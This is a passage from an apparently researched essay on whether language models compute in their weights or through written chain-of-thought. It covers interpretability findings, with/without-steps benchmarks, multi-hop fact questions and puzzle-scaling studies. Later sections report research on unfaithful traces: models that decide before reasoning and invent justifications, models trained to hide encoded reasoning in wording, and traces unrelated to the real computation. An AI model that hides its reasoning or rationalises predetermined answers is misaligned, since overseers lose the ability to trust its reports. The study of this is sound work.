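Claude 3.5 Haiku can also chain two facts without writing out the first. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so multi-step reasoning and a memorised association can both contribute to the same answer.

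The rhyming experiments are about control, the choice of what to do next. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before writing the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed words in the middle of the second line as well as its ending. In a sample of 25 poems, adding features for a different end word made the model finish the line with that word 70% of the time.

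Later passes read this plan from activations stored at the line break, although the written text doesn't contain it. Some state and control can therefore last for several tokens outside the written trace, which contradicts a strict version of the external-procedure view. But the plan covers only one line of verse, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

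### Intermediate results the model doesn't write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such unwritten results more systematically in newer Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations at a given layer would affect the chance that the model outputs a given token, now or later, and averages this effect over a thousand texts. This gives one direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary, which researchers can use to read a concept in the activations or replace it with another.

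When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, so the effect didn't come simply from answer information encoded with the intermediate concept.

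Opus 4.5 completed a longer chain when it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one pass. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed this order. The model therefore did three dependent steps without writing out the intermediate results. Because the last step finished so close to the final layer, the example suggests that chains of this kind are short, though one example can't establish a limit.

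The same stored concept can feed several different operations. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But the basic exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and it worked worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers somewhere else, or the lens may not capture how the model represents them, because the lens has only one direction per token.

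Many tasks don't depend on these concepts. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French", it named a French author when asked for a famous writer in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model had the language available in one form for flexible questions and in another for routine prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the weights contain only isolated heuristics, because something in them passes the same concept to whichever operation the question requires.

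Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens concepts at each position, except for words the model was already likely to say next. In the heaviest version of this removal, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely fell on simple classification and multiple-choice questions about facts. Accuracy on GSM8K word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think this is because the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

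That explanation is plausible, and it would mean the trace substitutes for an internal store that already exists. But the ablation's exception for likely next words complicates the comparison, because an intermediate result in a written solution is often the next thing to be written, so the ablation may have left it alone. Anthropic's summary said that the model without these concepts "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which seems too strong given how well the written solutions held up. Outsiders also cannot inspect the Claude models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

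### The circuit behind a written step

All these circuits produce an answer or a line of text without writing out intermediate steps. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens inside a model as it writes each step. The researchers trained small transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to track rearrangements of five objects. They used only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, which is just as hard in theory as the full problem. The model read all the instructions, then wrote the arrangement that resulted from each one in turn.

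In the circuit for a single step, an attention head brings the current instruction to the position of the last written arrangement, and neurons in the final few layers respond to the combination of the two. With 60 instructions and 60 arrangements, there are 3,600 combinations, and exactly 60 of them lead to any given next arrangement. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of the neurons they classified in the last feed-forward layer to a particular next arrangement, but only 15.5% of that layer's neurons responded to exactly the right 60 combinations. The others matched them imperfectly, and the right answer came from many neurons acting together.

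The step rule separates outcomes cleanly. Different combinations that lead to the same arrangement activate almost the same neurons, while those that lead to different arrangements activate almost entirely different ones. But the network implements the rule as a loose collection of neurons, much like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the model learned a robust algorithm. By their own account, however, the training data included every possible transition, so a memorised table would explain the circuit equally well.

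The model also used the written arrangement as its state. When the researchers replaced the previous arrangement with a wrong one, accuracy on the next step fell to 1.7%, while errors further back made almost no difference. We would expect a low score from a model that applies its rule to whatever arrangement is written, because applying the rule to a wrong arrangement always produces another wrong one.

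This changed when the model was trained on traces with wrong previous arrangements. It then gave the correct next step 89.6% of the time despite the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recover the true arrangement from activations left over from the step before. When they instead trained a model on traces with some steps missing, they could read the next three arrangements from its activations at a single position, with the later ones appearing in later layers. Depending on the traces it learns from, the same kind of network can thus keep its state in the written trace or partly in its activations, and do one step per pass or as many as three.

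The procedure still didn't work for lists of every length. A model trained on lists of up to 20 instructions was 99% accurate at 20 instructions, 53% at 23 and 0% at 30. A recurrent network, which carries its state forward internally, was still 100% accurate at 30. The table of transitions doesn't depend on length, so the transformer probably failed to find the current instruction in longer lists. The same kind of difficulty limited written graph search in Saparov and colleagues' experiments.

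None of these studies maps a comparable circuit for the reasoning of a large language model. The arithmetic studies cover single answers from older open models, and Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied newer Claude models answering directly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the kind of step that came next was always predictable, and the model had only 60 options for it. A model trained to reason at length must also decide whether to continue, check its work or try another approach, and circuit studies have barely begun to examine how it does this.

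## The same models tested with and without written steps

Circuit studies take a lot of work for each task and require access to a model's internals. A much easier experiment requires only the model's answers. Researchers ask a model the same question twice, once letting it work through the problem in writing and once telling it to answer immediately. The weights are the same both times, so any difference in accuracy must come from the written steps or from the way the researchers prevented them.

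### Reading the gap

Because the questions are also the same, the gap depends only on the answers that change. If b of n questions come out right only with steps and c come out right only without them,

gap = (b − c) / n.

Kurtulush tested models with and without written steps. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, answered 800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Written steps corrected 80 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, they corrected 39 answers and made 39 wrong, so accuracy stayed the same.

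A large gap between scores with and without written steps fits both the consolidation view and the external-procedure view. Part of the gap may only reflect lack of practice at answering directly, since developers train chat models to show their working. Kurtulush cites a check on this from the paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A model with six billion weights, trained to answer without steps, got 5.2% right, compared with 20.6% for a version that wrote them. Lack of practice is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

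Memorised answers distort the gap in the other direction, because they raise the score when the model answers without steps. A limit on answer length can distort it either way, by cutting off correct answers if it is too tight or leaving room for some working if it is too loose. Kurtulush mostly used a limit of 32 tokens for direct answers, which is enough for a line of arithmetic, so the model wasn't strictly limited to one forward pass.

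Scoring errors can matter even more. One led Kurtulush's first draft to report that written steps did serious harm on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The scoring program took the first standalone letter from A to D as the model's answer, so a response that began by discussing option A was scored as answering A. The harm disappeared once Kurtulush fixed this.

### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

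Kurtulush registered the hypotheses publicly in May 2026, before seeing most of the results. The study compares three open models on five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without written steps and then with them. MATH has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and HumanEval problems require writing short Python functions.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
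|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written steps raised scores by 54 to 68 points in mathematics and by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush had wrongly predicted that they would lower scores on MMLU. For code, the effect ranged from −28.7 to +23.2 points, but this comparison separates answers with and without steps less cleanly. The direct answers could run to 256 tokens, and a Python function is already a series of steps that the model reads back as it writes. The code test therefore compared writing code immediately with explaining it first. Kurtulush has no explanation for the large drop in the smallest model.

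Kurtulush checked for memorised answers by repeating the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the same problems. The gaps stayed between 60 and 65 points. The largest model's score without steps fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so memorisation may have helped it a little on the original problems, but it can't account for the gap.

### Does depth explain the gap?

Kurtulush also sorted the problems by an estimate of how many steps each one needs, using the number of calculations for GSM8K and the number of equations for MATH. These are the percentages for Qwen-2.5-32B:

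| Estimated steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, with steps | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, with steps | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

Direct answers get much worse as problems get longer, while answers with written steps barely change. The last GSM8K column contains only 14 problems, so 7.1% is one correct answer. Kurtulush reports the same pattern for code, but those direct scores average about 16%. That matches the 15.9% in an earlier draft, which Kurtulush traced to a scoring error and corrected to 62.2%, so the code pattern is probably left over from that error.

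The study has other weaknesses. It has one author and tested three fairly small models, none trained in long reasoning. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark to a type of computation, such as a chain of dependent operations, and had another language model classify individual questions independently. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.7. The labels matched on 96% of GSM8K problems but only 1.5% of ARC-Challenge questions. This low agreement mainly undermines the attempt to connect benchmarks to theorems, since the accuracy figures don't depend on the labels.

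Kurtulush attributes the pattern to the limited serial computation in a forward pass. That can't be the full explanation, because Qwen-2.5-32B failed on nearly half of the GSM8K problems that need a single calculation. Its 64 layers are surely enough for that. Longer problems also contain more numbers to keep apart and more opportunities for error. A collection of unreliable heuristics would produce much the same decline, even on problems well within the network's depth.

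An experiment with meaningless tokens gives a better reason to doubt that depth is the main obstacle. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler such as dots between the question and the answer. The dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they carry nothing from its top layer back to its bottom one. They add almost no serial computation, but they give every layer more positions to work in parallel. On small systems of equations, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 31% to 61%, which suggests that the model already had enough depth to solve these problems.

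Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that dots didn't help, so this ability seems to have come with newer models. Not all large models have it. Filler gave Qwen 3 480B a small gain on questions about the letters in names and none on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also compared activations during filler with those during written steps. With dots as filler, the intermediate results formed in the same order of layers as in an ordinary direct answer, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each result appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore gives the method in the weights more positions to run in, while writing out the steps changes how the model carries out the calculation.

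### What written steps are good for

A larger review found the same contrast between mathematics and other subjects as Kurtulush's small study. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of the same models with and without steps, from 110 papers at three conferences. Steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

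Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and got a similar result. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The average gains in the literature are much smaller than Kurtulush's, probably because they pool many kinds of models and tasks. In the 14-model tests, the gain on GSM8K reached 66.9 points.

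One experiment separated making a plan from carrying it out, to find out what the steps contribute. On GSM8K, a model first wrote a Python program to solve each problem. It then either answered immediately, worked through the program in writing, or handed it to a Python interpreter. Answering immediately after writing the program didn't produce most of the gain from written steps. Working through the program in writing did much better, and using the interpreter usually did better still.

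In these tests, the trace helped most by storing state while the model carried out a method. This supports the external-procedure view, but it doesn't show where the plan came from, because the model wrote the plan too. If the model can write a correct program but can't run it without more writing, its weights must contain a fairly general ability to choose a method.

The lack of a gain on other tasks is harder to interpret. A model may answer commonsense questions from its weights well enough that it doesn't need written steps. But these questions also have no agreed procedure to write out, so steps might add little even if the weights held only rough rules. Sprague and colleagues also point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because a model that writes steps uses more computation. They suggest comparing it with one that answers directly several times and combines the results.

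Some newer models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, which reduces the problem of an unfamiliar format. *SyntaxBench* (2026) includes two such models in its tests of operations on individual characters. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on tasks it had nearly mastered, while reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B rated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as sources with valid ones, with or without reasoning. Checking the statistics is the kind of written procedure that helps in mathematics, but giving the models room to write didn't make them do it.

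### Facts that lead to other facts

A word problem tests reading, planning and arithmetic together. Two-hop questions are simpler, because a model only has to find one fact and use it to look up another. For example, to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model needs to find that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year.

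A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed this route. Johansson is American, so her name alone suggests the right country. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) presents 7,232 questions that exclude most shortcuts of this kind. The researchers dropped questions whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also didn't count a correct answer if the model could still give it with the name removed from the question.

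When GPT-4o knew both facts, it combined them correctly 92.8% of the time with written steps and 7.6% of the time without them. Among the 41 models tested, larger ones were only slightly better at answering directly. Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set without precautions against shortcuts. Many earlier successes therefore probably came from shortcuts.

Without written steps, GPT-4o succeeded 84.5% of the time when the connecting fact was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the questions use a year as the connecting fact, so the overall score of 7.6% mostly reflects performance on those. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together.

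Researchers can also rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that a man called Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included direct answers to two-hop questions about other invented couples. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well with written steps but no better than chance without them, even though they had learned both facts perfectly.

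Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed. So storing the facts in the wrong order of layers doesn't seem to be the cause here, though it is the most likely reason for the similar failure in Pengmei and colleagues' experiment. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, and that the internal form of the name used for output may not work as the start of another lookup. Writing "Hay" down solves the problem, because the name then enters the bottom layer like any other word.

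The models did better when only one of the two facts was invented. Llama learned, for instance, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and had already learned from its original training who created Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. It had learned only about 65% of the second facts, so it combined the two in perhaps a third of the cases where it could have. It can't have memorised these combinations, because the people in the questions were invented for the experiment. It must therefore be able to use some of what it learned about Scala in any question whose first step leads to Scala.

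Models could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues warn that tests on real facts can make models look more capable than they are, because related facts often appear together, and that tests on invented facts can make them look less capable.

### Two hops, three hops and four

More recent models do better at this. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. A typical three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is number 34, the 34th state was Kansas, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera".

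With the same kind of filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop questions, while the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because users can't turn off its reasoning, so Greenblatt had to write the start of the model's answer and count any response that contained reasoning as wrong.

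Suppose Gemini has a general skill for using one stored fact to find the next, and that it works 60% of the time, however often Gemini has already used it. A three-hop question needs the skill twice, so Gemini should get 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of those right, which is close to the actual 34%. For four hops, the prediction is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, but every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. The comparison is rough because the mix of questions differs between lengths, but whatever Gemini does for two and three hops seems to stop working at four.

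The difficulty is more specific to facts in the weights than a shortage of layers would be, though the consolidation view would allow that explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4 at these questions, but it did far better when the prompt contained tables of all the facts it might need. When Greenblatt repeated the question and tables, the model followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. One pass through it is evidently long enough for four lookups in the prompt.

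### A general skill or wider coverage

Greenblatt's results show that direct answers are improving, but not why. On the consolidation view, newer models have learned a general way to use one retrieved fact to find another. Alternatively, they may have learned many more particular connections, which make each fact easier to retrieve from the ideas that usually lead to it. Either change would raise the score on questions about real people and elements.

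The gap between countries and years suggests that coverage matters a great deal, since a general skill should work almost as well with 1984 as with France. But even a general method might make more mistakes with years, because there are many more of them than a model can easily tell apart in its activations. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that some correct answers don't come from following the hops in order. In the small models it examines, a faint early recall of the final fact can influence the answer.

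The clearest evidence for coverage comes from an experiment that controlled everything the models read. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a workplace and a friend. The training text described all of them one fact at a time. For one group, it also contained combined statements, such as when a person's friend was born. With the best of nine versions of this text, a small model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about people in that group. On questions about everyone else, accuracy never exceeded 2% with any version, even though the models could usually recall the separate facts.

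Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Combined statements that named the friend in between left accuracy at 2% when used on their own. Statements that left the friend out raised it to between 54% and 71%. So seeing the intermediate step written out did not teach these models to combine the facts without it.

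This was a small experiment, and it doesn't show what happens in a model thousands of times larger. Balesni and colleagues' Scala questions and the concept swaps in Claude are evidence that large models have some reusable connections between facts. Most plausibly, newer models have a limited general ability to chain facts, which works only where training has made the next fact easy to retrieve.

A better test would repeat Karmim and colleagues' experiment with much larger models and a lot of ordinary text mixed in. If larger models improve equally on people whose facts they have only seen separately, they have learned to combine facts in general. If they improve only on people whose facts they have seen combined, the higher scores come from wider coverage. The test should also leave whole kinds of connection out of the combined statements, such as every connection that goes through a year,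 and include chains longer than any in training. Otherwise, a model could pass by learning one rule for friends' birthdays and another for friends' workplaces, which would be a better set of heuristics but not yet a general algorithm.

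## Whether written steps do the work and how far their procedures generalize

Even when written steps raise a model's score, the model may determine some answers early and write the rest of the trace to justify them. Researchers test for this by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. When the answer does depend on the steps, it is still unclear whether the method they follow works on problems of any size.

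### Cutting a trace short or adding a mistake

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed several tests of whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. They used a chat model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 traces, which averaged four sentences.

In one test, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence in turn, starting with no trace, and made the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after four, it didn't need the last two. In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. As with the altered carry in 478 + 356, a model that relies on its trace should then get the wrong answer.

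In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The share of the whole population with at least four is therefore 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's trace. The model then used the changed figure, even though 24% was still in the question, and calculated 20% of 30%, or 6%. That wasn't one of the choices, so it picked 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

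The last two columns of this table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the trace or added the mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and 1 means it always did.

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Trace cut short | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
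| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its steps for algebra but hardly at all for school science. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but barely raised accuracy. A model can therefore depend on its trace without becoming much more accurate, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the steps had no effect on the answers.

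Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, writing steps changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion weights than for the one with 175 billion. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, writing steps changed the answer less often as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. We would expect this if larger models can solve more problems in a single pass, and the mixed view predicts that easy problems will be the first to stop needing a trace.

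An unchanged answer is ambiguous in these tests. If the model gives the same answer without the trace, it can reach that answer another way, but it may still have used the trace when it had one. If it gives the same answer after a mistake is added to the trace, the result is ambiguous even when the trace never corrects the mistake, because the mistake may not have mattered. A changed answer is clearer evidence because it shows that the model was using the trace.

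### Deciding before writing

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for decisions that a model makes before its trace begins. They gave two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and descriptions of available tools, such as a weather lookup, and each model had to decide whether to call a tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict this choice from the model's activations just before the first word of the trace.

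For both models and both sets of requests, the probe had an above 90% chance of ranking a random case where the model called a tool above a random case where it didn't. Its predictions got worse early in the trace, then became almost perfect by the end. The decision the probe detected before the trace matched the one it detected at the end more than 80% of the time.

A probe can predict a choice without having found its cause. If someone asks about the weather and there is a weather tool, the choice is obvious from the request, and the probe may only be detecting that. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decision directly. They averaged the activations for cases with and without a tool call and took the difference,

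v = μ(tool) − μ(no tool).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations makes the model more likely to call a tool, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to. At the strongest setting, these changes reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and whether v was added or subtracted. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

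The traces usually adapted to the new decision. When someone asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned that the user might want the volume control after all and set the volume to 100. On one set of requests, two other language models agreed on how to classify 58 traces in which the push had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They classified 53 of these as containing invented facts, settings or intentions.

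Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can decide before they reason. But they kept adding the vector while the model wrote its trace, so the experiment can't show that the early decision was enough to determine the outcome. Adding the vector also worked better on Qwen3-4B with reasoning on than off. In one comparison, it produced new tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. Reasoning shouldn't make so much difference if the trace only justifies a decision already made. It seems more likely that each dubious sentence raised the chance of another, and that the trace helped cause the choice it rationalised.

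Deciding whether to call a tool is also a yes-or-no choice that takes little serial computation, but the same model depends heavily on written steps for other tasks. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) chose three kinds of puzzle, including date calculations, on which Qwen3-4B got fewer than 20% right without a trace and more than 90% with one. On those puzzles, the steps must usually hold intermediate results that the model can't compute in a single pass. The same model can therefore use its trace to work out an answer on one task and to justify one on another.

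### Measuring how much a trace matters

Liu and colleagues proposed a score for how much a model needs its trace. If p is the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, and q is the probability of the same answer without one, then

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

The score is near 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without the trace and 0 if nothing changes. It works for any task and doesn't require access to the model's activations, but it exaggerates small changes when the model is almost certain. A fall in the answer's probability from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, while a fall from 50% to 10% scores only 0.54. The score is therefore safer for comparing versions of one model during training, as Liu and colleagues do, than for estimating the share of the reasoning that happens in the trace.

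Two further scores come from replacing the trace instead of removing it, one with a paraphrase and the other with reasoning from an unrelated task. They can detect a model that hides information in its choice of words or punctuation, which Liu and colleagues call encoded reasoning. Rewording such a trace would spoil the answer even if the ordinary meaning stayed the same. An encoded trace, like a garbled one, would still fit the external-procedure view. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of encoded reasoning in their model, whose accuracy hardly changed when another model reworded its traces.

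### Dots and irrelevant text

Replacing the steps with filler tests whether a model benefits from the extra passes alone. When Lanham and colleagues used rows of dots as long as the model's traces, accuracy didn't rise on any set of questions and fell slightly on some. But Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a newer model.

A fall in accuracy can also be misleading, because a long row of dots is unusual input for a language model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single set of three dots in its version of the test, because other researchers had found that repeated filler makes the measurements less reliable.

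Training can get a model used to written steps that are meaningless or irrelevant. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained models to stay accurate while meaningless dots replaced their written steps. Liu and colleagues trained their own model on mismatched traces, pairing a question about a string of bits with reasoning about dates, and a question about dates with reasoning about islands on a map, but keeping the final answers correct. Using their three scores, they could distinguish this model from others that they had trained to encode their reasoning or to justify an answer the models already had.

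Models can therefore learn to compute while writing text that has nothing to do with the question. But, as with Brauer and colleagues' filler, text that doesn't depend on the results of that computation lets a model do more work in parallel but adds almost no serial steps. So success with dots would not show that the weights can run a procedure of any length.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A trace that carries state may still follow a method that works only on small problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255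 for eight.

Shojaee and colleagues tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, but the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed at around seven or eight disks and reached zero soon after. Versions without reasoning failed earlier. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached the point of collapse, although they were mostly far below their limit of about 64,000 tokens. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed general methods for solving problems.

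In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. One objection was that the required answers were too long, since at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Lawsen acknowledged that this can't explain a collapse at eight disks, and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. One model had written that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long.

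Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list, so it doesn't explain these mistakes. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely.

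### Crossing the river

Lawsen's other main objection was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They removed the unsolvable cases from the revised version and pointed out that most models were already failing with three pairs, when the solution takes only 11 moves.

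Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and with a four-person boat it reliably solved the puzzle for up to 100 pairs. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The version with 100 pairs is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Nobody leaves their own agent, so the rule is never broken, and 197 crossings are enough. A model that finds this loop needs to remember only which pair comes next. Its success is good evidence that a written procedure can run for about 200 steps, but it doesn't show much skill at search. With four or five pairs and three seats, no such simple loop exists, and the model has to plan around the rule.

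The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues noticed this too, since the models that failed an 11-move river puzzle could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. They suspected that large river puzzles are rare on the web. This is a reason to doubt that the models had a general search method, which shouldn't depend so much on whether a puzzle is familiar.

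### How small errors add up

Even a model that knows a general algorithm will often fail on long problems if it makes occasional mistakes. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
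|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Making errors ten times rarer lets the model complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Checking its work has the same effect. If a model with 99.9% accuracy per step catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%, provided the checks don't introduce new errors.

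*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the Tower of Hanoi results to an accumulation of small random errors. Each language model received a simple rule for choosing the disk to move. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its lowest 1 is third from the right, so move 12 moves the third-smallest disk. The language models had to list the first moves for ten disks. Although they didn't have to discover the method, their accuracy collapsed as the list got longer, and the curve matched the prediction of the paper's error model.

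The same explanation would account for why supplying the algorithm didn't help in Shojaee and colleagues' tests. A model that already knows the method but has trouble carrying it out won't gain much from being told it again. But the simplest version of this explanation, which assumes the same chance of error at every step, doesn't fit their other results. A first mistake at around move 40 with eight disks suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks only about 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on it. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

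Each step seems to get harder as the puzzle grows. The model has more disks to track, and a larger puzzle may also be less familiar. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it did slightly worse with eight disks, so random sampling isn't the main cause. Saparov and colleagues' small models had similar trouble when they wrote out their searches.

### Longer runs and unfamiliar problems

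*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures execution on its own by having models repeat a simple operation, looking up information and combining it with a running result. Ordinary models could manage only a few steps in one turn without a chain of thought, but many more with one. Their own past errors made further errors more likely, which the paper calls self-conditioning. Deleting earlier history from the context reduced this effect. Asking the models to check their answers didn't remove it completely.

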